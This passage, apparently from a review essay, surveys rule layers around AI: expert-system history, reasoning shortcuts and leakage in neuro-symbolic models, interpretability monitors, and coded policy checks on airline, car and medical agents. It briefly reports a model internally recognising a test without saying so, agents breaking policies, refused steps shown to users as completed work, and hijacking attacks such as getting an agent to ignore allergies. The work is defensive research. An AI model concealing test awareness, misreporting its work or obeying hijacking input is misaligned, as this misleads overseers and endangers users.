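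A company might have abandoned a good knowledge base because the computer it ran on was obsolete, but this cannot fully explain why companies abandoned KEE knowledge bases. KEE began on specialised LISP machines, and ordinary workstations with many more customers soon overtook them. By 1988, however, KEE also ran on workstations from Sun, Apollo and DEC, and Lockheed's copy ran on a Sun.

IntelliCorp's business, too, depended on more than the quality of KEE's design. Senator explains that customers wanted finished systems for their own industries, whereas companies like IntelliCorp sold tools without the knowledge such systems needed. Collecting that knowledge was the main expense. IntelliCorp later converted KEE to run on PCs and sold its assets to the software company Tricentis in 2019.

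All three DARPA projects had stopped using KEE's rules, but Lockheed does not say why, so this may not count against KEE. The rules may have been too slow or too hard to maintain, or the projects may have moved to other software. Only some had given up KEE entirely, which suggests that at least one kept the frames and dropped the rules. Ford's redesign of STAR-PLAN had done much the same. Two cases with different histories are limited evidence, but in both, the description of the domain stayed in use after the rules were dropped.

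Senator draws three lessons for the current boom in language models: researchers should be careful about their claims, an AI technique is often most useful as one component of a larger application, and developers should start from a problem that users actually have. The paper is a retrospective essay and does not test these lessons. Senator also accepts that language models may meet or exceed expectations and transform the world, as the internet did.

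The lesson about components is the most relevant to rule layers. Senator reports that rule processing survived by moving into ordinary software, including Oracle's database system. A rule inside a database can apply to a change no matter which program requests it, as KEE's value checks did, whereas a stand-alone expert system affects only the people and programs that consult it.

Some of the old obstacles have also become smaller. Running a few thousand rules no longer requires a LISP machine, and language models can handle varied wording that a fixed set of conditions would miss. Structural tests like DEVA's are easier to apply to a rule language with a precise definition. Maintenance has changed less, because someone still has to notice when a product, law or medical guideline changes, find every rule that depends on it, and know why those rules were written as they were.

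## Experiments on whether learned predicates keep their meaning

A doctor who read MYCIN's rule on tetracycline might not have known its purpose, but knew what "under eight" meant. A rule layer's predicates can lose such clear meanings if a network learns them during training. Designers often label only the final answers, because that takes less work. A driving log already records when the vehicle stopped, but someone would have to go through the pictures to mark every pedestrian and red light. Training then adjusts the network until the rules produce the right answers from its predicates, but no step checks whether the predicates match what the pictures show.

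Predicates learned this way can have the wrong meanings and still produce right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a research overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), calls this a *reasoning shortcut*.

### A swap that leaves every answer right

Suppose a program has a network that reads two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and a rule that answers yes if exactly one of them is a 1. The network reads each digit separately, and it has learned to report every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

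| Digits in the pictures | Digits the network reports | Answer under the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No | No |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No | No |

The model answers every row correctly but misidentifies every digit. The rule is correct and easy to read. For the second row, the trace would be "the first digit is a 1, the second is not, so exactly one is a 1", which is a valid argument from two false statements. More training data would not help, since the table already covers every possible pair. A hard output layer would not help either, because the outputs already satisfy the rule.

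If the program had to give the sum of the digits instead, the swap would fail because two 0s would add up to 2. Whether right answers imply true predicates therefore depends partly on the rules. Marconato and colleagues list three other factors: which cases the training data cover, what the training score rewards, and which functions the network can learn.

The harm appears when someone reuses the predicates for another task. In an example that Marconato and colleagues take from earlier work, a vehicle must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. Someone then installs it in an ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance drives at pedestrians. Anyone reviewing the new rule would have approved it, because the rule itself is sensible. Formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that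 the vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true does not show that it stops for pedestrians if the network uses that predicate for red lights.

### Counting shortcuts before training

Designers can sometimes find out in advance whether a task allows shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a set of test tasks, and countrss, a program that counts how many ways of reading the inputs give the right answer for every training example.

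Their smallest examples have three digits, each 0 or 1, so the counts are easy to reproduce by hand. The network might assign its three outputs to the three pictures in any of 6 orders. Each output might give its digit correctly, swap 0 and 1, always give 0, or always give 1. That makes 6 × 4³ = 384 possible readings.

- If the rule is that all three digits must be 1, a complete training set leaves 6 readings, which differ only in the order of the digits.
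- If the rule is that an odd number of digits must be 1, a complete training set leaves 24. The 6 orders all survive, and in each the network can either report all the digits correctly or swap 0 and 1 in any two of the three positions.
- With a single training example, the "odd number" rule leaves 192 readings. The "all three" rule leaves 48 if the example's answer is yes and 336 if it is no.

One reading in each count is the intended one, so any count above 1 means that a shortcut exists.

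Counting shortcuts gets much harder as tasks grow. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The paper also shows that checking only for pairs of values that could be swapped can miss shortcuts, because a longer cycle, such as reading 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, can survive even when the rules distinguish the values pair by pair.

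### How far answers and predicates diverge

In the most encouraging recent experiment, a few labels greatly improved how well a system recognised its predicates. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tested DeepProbLog, which joins a network to a probabilistic logic program, on adding two digits after training that left the digits ambiguous. When DeepProbLog learned from the sums alone, its F1 score for recognising the digits was 4%. With one labelled example of each digit, it was 96%. On a task about patterns of coloured shapes, the F1 score for shapes and colours rose from 25% to 94%. An F1 score falls both when a system misses a predicate and when it reports one wrongly.

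The labelled examples serve as prototypes. The network represents each picture as a point in space, and training adds a penalty unless the labelled picture of a 3 lies nearest to the point that stands for 3. A new picture then gets the predicate of the nearest prototype. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains why so few labels can be enough. If the network learns only that two digits add up to 10, nine pairs fit equally well, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. A labelled picture of each digit determines which pair the pictures show.

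rsbench shows in more detail how very low the method's starting point is. Bortolotti and colleagues ran five kinds of model ten times each on three tasks. The first was adding digits, with training pairs that never mixed odd and even. The second was deciding whether several pictures of coloured shapes fitted the same pattern. The third was deciding what a vehicle was allowed to do in computer-generated traffic scenes. Each pair in the table gives the F1 score for answers, then the score for predicates, both in percent. The last column gives only the score for answers, after the researchers changed the traffic rules to let the vehicle cross red lights in emergencies.

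| Model | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Traffic scenes | Traffic scenes, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks use explicit rules, which Logic Tensor Networks turns into degrees of truth. On digit sums, DeepProbLog scored 94% on the answers but 6% on the digits, and it used only about half of the ten digits. Only the concept bottleneck model was trained with any predicate labels, such as 100 labelled examples covering four of the digits. It predicted the predicates best on all three tasks but often gave the worst answers.

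The predicate scores are less certain for the ordinary network and for CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures. Neither outputs predicates, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract them from the models' internal activity with a method that adds its own errors.

All five models did worse under the changed traffic rules, but the size of the drop did not follow their predicate scores. CLIP had the lowest predicate score and lost the least, while the concept bottleneck model had the highest and lost 15 points. The average score over all predicates is a poor guide to the drop because the effect of a rule change depends on a few of them. For example, confusing a pedestrian with a red light matters far more for an ambulance than confusing a parked car with another obstacle.

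### Which remedies help

Labelling the predicates is the most direct remedy, but it does not always work. According to Marconato and colleagues, labels and prototypes have both prevented shortcuts in tests with digits and geometric shapes, but neither has done so on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam pictures. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports significantly better predicates on BDD-OIA, but this improvement does not show that every shortcut was removed. In the worst case, somebody would have to label every combination of predicates, because a flexible network can get the labelled combinations right and still get the rest wrong.

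Training on several tasks at once can also narrow down what the predicates mean. In an example that Marconato and colleagues use, the only training data are a picture of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and a picture of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A network could classify the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If the network must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second, these labels give the wrong answer for the second picture, because 3 is larger than 2 but 1 is not larger than 4. But the network could keep its wrong labels for the 4 and the 5, classify the 3 as 4 and the 2 as 1, and get both tasks right.

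Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that asking for the product as well as the sum leaves only the intended reading. Reading 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3 gives the same sums and products, because neither depends on the order of the numbers. Only the intended reading remains if the network also has to give the comparison. Shortcuts are easy to miss even in an example with four digits, which is a good reason to count them with a program.

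Well-chosen training cases can achieve the same without a new task. If the training set also includes a pair of 5s labelled with the sum 10, the model can only classify a 5 as a 5. The first example then fixes the value of the 4. Another picture, of 5 and 3 with the sum 8, fixes the value of the 3, which in turn fixes the 2.

Adding rules is another way to help predicates keep their meaning. For example, a rule can state that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break this rule whenever a training picture shows a pedestrian and a green light. Class descriptions like those in KEE's frames could supply such facts. But *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) finds that an ontology improves the predicates only where it settles something the training labels left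 open. True facts about traffic don't help unless at least one of them separates predicates that the network confuses.

Designers who can't remove a shortcut may still be able to find out which predicates it affects. The bears method trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and rewards them for reaching right answers through different predicates. In the driving task, one network might take pedestrians for red lights while another does the reverse, but all would agree on green lights. Their averaged prediction is then uncertain about the first two predicates and confident about the third. People can distrust the uncertain predicates or label those first. Marconato and colleagues report that this takes fewer labels than the usual ways of choosing what to label, partly because an ordinary network tends to be confident even when its predicates are wrong.

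A network can express such doubt properly only if its probabilities for the digits can depend on each other. If the pictures show a 1 and a 0, the network in the table of swapped digits should give equal probability to "1, 0" and "0, 1". But many networks estimate each digit independently. Such a network can only lower its confidence to a 50% chance that each digit is 1, so it also gives a 25% chance to "1, 1" and to "0, 0". Half of its probability is then on pairs that produce the wrong answer. Averaging several networks avoids this, and so does NeSyDM, a newer method that fills in the predicates step by step so that each can depend on the others.

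If networks that get every answer right disagree on the predicates, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A predicate can accurately detect what it names and still pass on other information. This is easy to study in *concept bottleneck models*, where a network scores each picture on a list of predicates, such as "has wings", and a simple final layer computes the answer from those scores alone. Unlike in DeepProbLog, the final layer is learned, but people can still read how much weight it gives each predicate.

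Suppose such a model has to distinguish gulls from albatrosses, and its only predicate is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the predicate should not help. But during training the network may learn to give gulls a score of 0.93 and albatrosses 0.97. Both scores mean "yes", yet the final layer can tell the birds apart perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.95. This is called *leakage*. Someone who read the explanation would conclude that the model recognised an albatross from the fact that it has wings.

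*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, measures it for each predicate with the formula

max(0, [I(c, y) − I(c\*, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is how much of that uncertainty a predicate removes. The network's predicate is c, and the true one is c\*. If half the birds are gulls, H(y) is 1 bit. The true predicate removes none of this uncertainty and the network's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

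*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs, training each once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had an average leakage of 0.052. Concept embedding models, which replace each score with a list of numbers, had 0.098, and a version that represents each predicate as a probability distribution had 0.108. The fourth design, ECBM, had only 0.002, but this is because it predicts the answer from the picture and not from its predicates, so the predicates did not need to carry extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts this kind of bypass as a source of leakage. It is also a failure of complete mediation, since the decision does not pass through the part that people can inspect.

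None of this would reveal the network that swaps 0 and 1. A digit and its opposite carry the same information about the answer, so the swapped network's leakage is zero. CBM-Bench also scores purity by comparing how well the network's best and second-best predicates match each true one. This score is also based on shared information and would be just as high for the swapped network as for a correct one, so leakage and reasoning shortcuts need separate tests.

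Another way to detect leakage is to replace the predicted predicate values with the true ones and measure accuracy. If the final layer relies on what the predicates mean, accuracy should rise or stay the same. If it relies on the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, replacing both with "yes" removes that information, and accuracy falls. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports this test, with the dataset's labels standing in for a person who corrects every predicate.

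The paper also retrained each model after shuffling the predicate labels among the pictures, so that a picture of a frog might have the labels of a lorry. A model that depended on what the labels meant could then only guess, with an accuracy of 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. The paper's design showed no leakage on either test. An earlier design, the label-free concept bottleneck model, leaked strongly because its final layer could predict the class from the exact values of the scores.

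The simplest protection for a rule layer is to pass it only yes or no for each predicate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" models that do this. The gull and the albatross would then both be "yes", and the model could not tell them apart. Symbolic rules like KEE's have this protection by default, but rules that compute with probabilities do not. A network could still pass on the answer by marking gulls as wingless, but anyone who compared its predicates with a few labelled pictures would notice.

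Longer lists of predicates bring back the problem. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers a bottleneck whose "predicates" are random directions in the space where a network represents pictures. If the classes are separable in that space, they remain separable with high probability once the number of random predicates is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. A model with a few hundred meaningless predicates could therefore be about as accurate as one with meaningful predicates, so its accuracy would not be evidence that its predicates were named correctly. The paper proposes a tree of small decisions, each with its own short list of predicates. With *m* decisions, separating all the classes takes about *m* times as many random predicates, which leaves less room for leakage but does not prove that the tree's predicates mean what their names suggest.

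The final layer can also be wrong when the predicates are right. Marconato and colleagues report that when a system learns both its predicates and its rules, labels can make the predicates accurate but leave the rules wrong. Writing the rules by hand, as in KEE, avoids this problem, which is an advantage over a bottleneck with a learned final layer.

### From digits to large models

These benchmarks are good for showing what is possible. One swapped network is enough to refute the claim that correct rules and perfect answers guarantee true predicates, and the underlying proof holds even with unlimited data. A larger network does not remove the ambiguity, since it can learn at least as many wrong readings.

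The benchmarks cannot show how often a large model would end up with such a reading. The designers of rsbench chose rules and training data that were certain to allow shortcuts, and most of its networks had to learn their predicates from scratch. A model pretrained on millions of captioned pictures has learned to associate the word "pedestrian" with pedestrians before anybody attaches a rule to it. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to combine the effects of two of the remedies above, predicate labels and training on several tasks. A language model that only receives a question about a letter, and is not trained through the rules, cannot learn a swap from them. If a designer later trained it on the rules' answers alone, the ambiguity could return.

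Large models can misreport predicates for other reasons. Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which vision-language models failed to identify some basic visual properties. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined ten such models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on pictures that contradict what is usually true. Shown a blue banana and asked for its colour, a model may answer "yellow". The paper found that the internal activity of all ten models clearly represented what was in the picture, even when the answer followed the usual association in language. A rule about yellow fruit would then receive a false fact even though the model had represented the banana as blue.

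### Checking predicates from inside

If the right fact is present inside the model, an interpretability tool might be able to read it out and compare it with the reported predicate. Lindsey writes that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is basing some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

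One of the tools is a *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its two parts start as copies of the model under study. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both parts when the reconstruction is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

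Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. In principle, the same kind of swap could therefore happen as with the digits. If the first part wrote "red light" for pedestrians and the second part interpreted it that way, the reconstruction would be just as good. A wholesale swap seems unlikely because both parts start from a model that already uses words in their ordinary sense. Smaller distortions are harder to rule out, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were right to check their case studies with independent methods.

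Other researchers look for predicates in single neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that offers a working hypothesis, reports that Goodfire's hopeful results on neurons extend to image networks. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image network were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the network's design raised the share to 99–100%. A neuron that responded only to pedestrians would be a useful second check on the predicate "pedestrian".

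Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, with no further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anyone with labelled examples can also test the predicate directly by counting how often the network gets it wrong. Tools that examine the model's internal activity are therefore most useful for unlabelled cases, where they can flag a predicate that disagrees with that activity and send it to a person.

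## Experiments with rule checks on the actions of AI agents

A rule that depends only on stored data avoids most of these problems. An airline's database records whether a flight has left, so no network has to recognise this from a picture or a letter. Such rules suit AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, or functions that a program provides. An airline's agent might have one tool for looking up a booking and another for cancelling it. Before a call takes effect, ordinary code can check it against the database and refuse it if it breaks a rule.

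The broadest study of these checks is *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers reviewed the benchmarks (sets of test tasks) used for agent safety. They worked out which requirements code could enforce in two of these benchmarks and in a medical one from outside the review. They then ran agents on all three with and without the code that enforced those requirements.

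### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues illustrate their checks with an airline agent based on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer.

| Kind of check | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, confirm that it belongs to the customer who is asking |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the customer |
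| Temporal logic | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the model |
| User confirmation | Have the program, and not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary in place of the model's own text |

Schema constraints most closely resemble KEE's rejection of illegal slot values. They reject a malformed call whatever the circumstances, just as KEE rejected Fred as the owner of TRUCK1. API validation can also compare one record with another. The airline forbids cancelling a booking only if its flight has already left. A value class would not catch this, because "cancelled" is a legal status for a booking, so a KEE builder would have needed an active value.

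KEE also differed in attaching its checks to the data, so they applied whichever part of the program made a change. Hong and colleagues attach theirs to the tools, so if two tools can alter a booking's status, both need the check. If one lacks it, the agent can use that tool to break the rule.

Even here the model has some influence over the facts. The original cancellation tool took only a ticket number. The researchers added a customer number so that the code could compare it with the ticket's owner, but the model supplies that number. If a stranger asked to cancel Ana's ticket and the model copied her number from the booking record, the check would pass. Taking the number from the customer's login would prevent this. Six of the 16 airline tools needed extra information of this kind from the model.

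### How many requirements code can enforce

Hong and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks for agent safety or security. In 49 of them, the agent gets no safety instructions. In one of these, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 give only a general goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the key word. Together, these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only 7 benchmarks state verifiable requirements, and the other 5 were unclear.

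This finding concerns researchers' tests, and companies may well have more precise rulebooks. But missing rules are hard to recover afterwards. The researchers tried to reconstruct them from the expected answers in other benchmarks, and gave up. For example, no sensible rule would make an agent refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions" but answer nearly the same question worded "after assessing recent discussions", as one benchmark requires.

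Five of the seven verifiable benchmarks have rules that apply across tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job. An airline agent has few tools, so someone can write down what it must not do with each. It is much harder to write such rules for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

The second part of the study used the policies of τ²-Bench's airline agent and of CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car, along with MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. The researchers set aside sentences that only gave information. Code could enforce 42 of the remaining 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records, or 93 of 126 (74%) in total. Only 5 of the 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more work to build. The rest needed simpler checks, mostly API validation.

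The researchers made these judgements themselves. They settled borderline cases by discussion and published their labels, but did not report how often people labelling separately agreed. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they generated one with GPT-5.2 and an automated hazard analysis.

The machine-written policy had the lowest share of enforceable requirements of the three, at 60%, compared with 86% for the two human-written policies together, so it did not inflate the result. All five difficult cases also came from it. However, GPT-5.2 was prompted to write verifiable rules, and a real hospital's policy might contain more vague ones. Ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements were left without a check because writing one would have required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Gathering such knowledge was also the main expense of expert systems.

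*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports a count that seems to contradict the airline figure, but it measures what a check can settle from the tool call alone. The paper divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up. By the paper's labels, 10 of those 29 need only a look-up, which API validation can do. The call and the database together therefore settle 24 of the 43 requirements, or 56%.

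The comparable figure for Hong and colleagues is 34 of 51 (67%), because API validation alone covers 34 of their 42 enforceable airline requirements (81%). The other eight rely on schema constraints, confirmation screens or fixed messages, so much of the disagreement is about whether a company would be willing to change how its agent talks to customers.

### Task success with and without the checks

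In the third part of the study, the agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Every agent had the full policy in its instructions, whether or not code enforced it.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
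| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, the reported rate of violations is zero in every row. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this holds by construction. The code that refuses a call also defines what counts as a violation, so no violation could be recorded even if the code contained a mistake. CAR-bench's own score for following the policy rose from 0.83 to 0.97, which is better evidence, although a language model does part of the scoring.

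The violation rates without checks may also include some harmless runs. When a call lacked information that a check required, the researchers rewound the run and asked the model for the information. If the model could not supply it, they counted the run as unsafe.

Task success rose in every row, and the gains for the car and for medical records are statistically significant. Neither airline gain is significant. There were only 50 airline tasks, and GPT-5's gain is a single task. But a medical agent that had no dedicated tools and built its own web requests completed 64% of its tasks, only 3 percentage points less than the checked agent, and that difference could be chance.

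The study therefore gives some evidence that checks help the agent and none that they hinder it. The researchers suggest that the agent can see from a refusal what it did wrong and try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. This explanation fits the runs they read, but they did not test it separately.

### Tests by other groups

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-5 already broke far fewer rules than GPT-4o. Three other groups have added coded checks to τ²-Bench's airline agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) introduced four checks that read the database. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) derived its checks from the airline's policy. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an existing system, using checks that GPT-5.4 wrote with some human guidance.

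| Study | Model | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 39% | 54% |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Kang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Kang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 51.0% |

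The set-ups differ, so the results are best compared within each row. Checks helped in the first three rows and did harm in the last three, which suggests that their effect depends heavily on how good they are.

Reddy and colleagues audited their checks' refusals one by one, comparing each with the benchmark's reference solution. The check on cancellations was right in all 161 of its refusals, while the check on baggage was right in only 2 of 42. Anyone could read the rules in both checks, but only the audit revealed this difference. In a larger set of five checks, only removing the one on cancellations lowered task success. A check on passenger numbers never refused wrongly but still did not raise task success, perhaps because an agent can stop at a refusal without finding a permitted way to finish. On one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

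The cancellation check helped most in a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Agents with the check handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so in at most 1 of 16. The false information didn't affect the check because its code used the booking record instead of the customer's account.

These gains arise partly because the benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. Its retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, and adding checks there lowered success from 40 to 37 out of 64, partly because one of the checks had a bug. A real airline's booking system may already block cancellation of a ticket for a flight that has left. If so, the experiments measure the benefit of moving a rule from the prompt into code, and a separate layer on top of a well-built system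 would add less.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit, as their check did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the airline's rules. They also compared ways of giving an agent the same information in simulated projects, where it had to complete each step once and in a permitted order. Qwen3-235B, working without step-by-step reasoning, completed 38% of ten-step projects when it had only the conversation. The rate rose to 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an explicit instruction at each turn, and 98% with code that refused wrong steps.

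Binding checks need accurate records, though. When the researchers introduced an average of 0.8 errors per project into the stored state, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%. Users may also not be told that a step was refused. With one model, 70 of 86 refused steps looked to the user like completed work before the researchers had the program add a notice in the same turn. On a different benchmark, where the check relied on a model's judgement of free text, enforcement made a smaller model do worse than it did with no help.

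ToolGuard's poor results come from refusing too much. It blocked between 71% and 79% of all attempted changes, and many of those were legitimate. Kang and colleagues were promoting a rival, a second language model that reads the conversation, so they had a reason to stress this. But they also prove a limit on any check that cannot see the conversation. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the call and everything said before it. A check that scores compliance from the call alone has an extra average squared error of at least

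E[Var(p | call)]

Suppose half of a set of identical booking calls follow a clear "yes" from the customer and the other half follow no answer. Then p is either 1 or 0, and the extra error is 0.25. A check that can only allow or refuse must treat both kinds of call alike, so it is wrong about one of them. A confirmation screen solves this by storing the customer's "yes" as a record that the code can read.

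The most recent test, from November 2026, uses rules written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, allow a call only under this condition:

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred)

They prove that their program applies exactly this test to every call it receives, including calls with missing or malformed data, which it refuses. In Reddy and colleagues' system, by contrast, a call goes through if one of the checks crashes. This repeats the mistake in the first runway rule, where missing data counted as permission.

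Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 45 rules covering the airline, retail and telecom agents. At least 33 forbidden calls changed stored data without the rule checks, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%), and none did with the checks. Hong and colleagues found a much higher rate of 20% for GPT-5, but the 2% counts only completed changes and includes the retail and telecom agents as well as the airline's.

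Overall task success was 72.7% without checks, 68.9% when a refusal gave no reason, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and added a hint. Compared with the rate without checks, only the drop to 68.9% is statistically significant. These results mildly support the idea that explanations help agents recover, although the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

Formal rules also let a program search for a permitted alternative to a refused call. The program found a fix for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, and proved that the rules allowed it. The fix was usually a refund to the original method of payment. The agents never received these fixes, so the effect on task success is unknown.

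The proof holds only if the written rules are right, the stored data are accurate and every call that matters passes through the program. Customer confirmations were a weak point in the experiment because a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. In another test, which involved attempts to hijack the agent, the checks cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the strict checks also made the agent much less useful, cutting its success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because it had no permission to change anything.

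### Requirements that code could not enforce

Hong and colleagues sorted the remaining 33 requirements into four kinds.

Some rules concern manner, such as a medical assistant's duty to stay neutral. Others forbid fabrication. For example, the airline's agent may give only information that came from the customer or a tool. A response template guarantees this for a fixed message, but not for text the model writes.

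Procedural requirements set the order of a conversation. For example, the agent may have to ask who the customer is before asking about the trip. Temporal logic can specify the order of tool calls, but not of these questions, because they are not tool calls. The last kind of requirement needs common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", so somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

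Rewording can make some of these requirements enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking agent in two, so that one part starts handling the trip only after the other has identified the customer. This is stricter than the original requirement, and a customer who opens with "I need to be in Boston on Friday" might have to repeat it.

For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to read and code can enforce it without fail, but it differs from the original policy. A customer who writes "I'd like compensation, please" does not qualify, and an agent could tell customers to type the word, which would satisfy the new rule but break the original one. They reasonably present such rewordings as an engineering decision, but someone who knows the original policy has to judge what the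 new wording gives up.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that it is what makes language models worth having. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set of readable rules fully described what a language model does.
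2. Those rules would amount to an expert system.
3. Expert systems have proved weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and a model's valuable abilities are the ones that rules cannot capture.

Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text. Ding's best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones and the force of the blade, and each of these depends on the others. A list of if-then rules therefore wouldn't teach an apprentice to cut as Ding does.

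The third step is weaker than it looks, because it is true of the expert systems that people managed to build, and a full description of a language model would be enormously larger than any of them. The history shows that nobody could write such rules by hand, but it doesn't settle whether they could exist. It also doesn't follow that rules can't capture anything valuable. A model that tells a reader when the library closes is useful, even though a very simple program could do the same.

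Even if the argument succeeded, a rule layer would only have to limit what the model can do with its abilities, not reproduce them. Gathering from a rambling message that a passenger would accept a later flight but must sit next to a child takes skill that nobody could write down, but a rule can check whether the original flight has left with one look-up. Cheng makes this reply in the same paper, arguing that permission controls limit a system's behaviour without depending on its internal state. Shields also restrict an agent's actions without describing how it chooses them.

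The reply works only if code can recognise a forbidden action without the skill that rules cannot capture. Deciding whether a passenger has asked for compensation, or whether a medical answer is neutral, takes some of that skill. About a quarter of the requirements in the three policies are of this kind, but that share is a poor guide to how much they matter. In the medical tests by Sankar and colleagues, five kinds of direct attack still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time with the checks on. These included manipulating a diagnosis and getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies. Such attacks can cause harm through the agent's answer alone, without any tool call that the rules could block.

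## Experiments with rules applied to what a model reads

A system that applies rules to an agent's answers as well as its tool calls needs a way to read those answers. Recent designs usually use a language model, which passes the facts it finds to a rule engine. A language model may also have produced the rules by translating a policy that people wrote in ordinary prose. The system can therefore fail by misreading an answer or by mistranslating the policy.

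### One policy sentence, two possible errors

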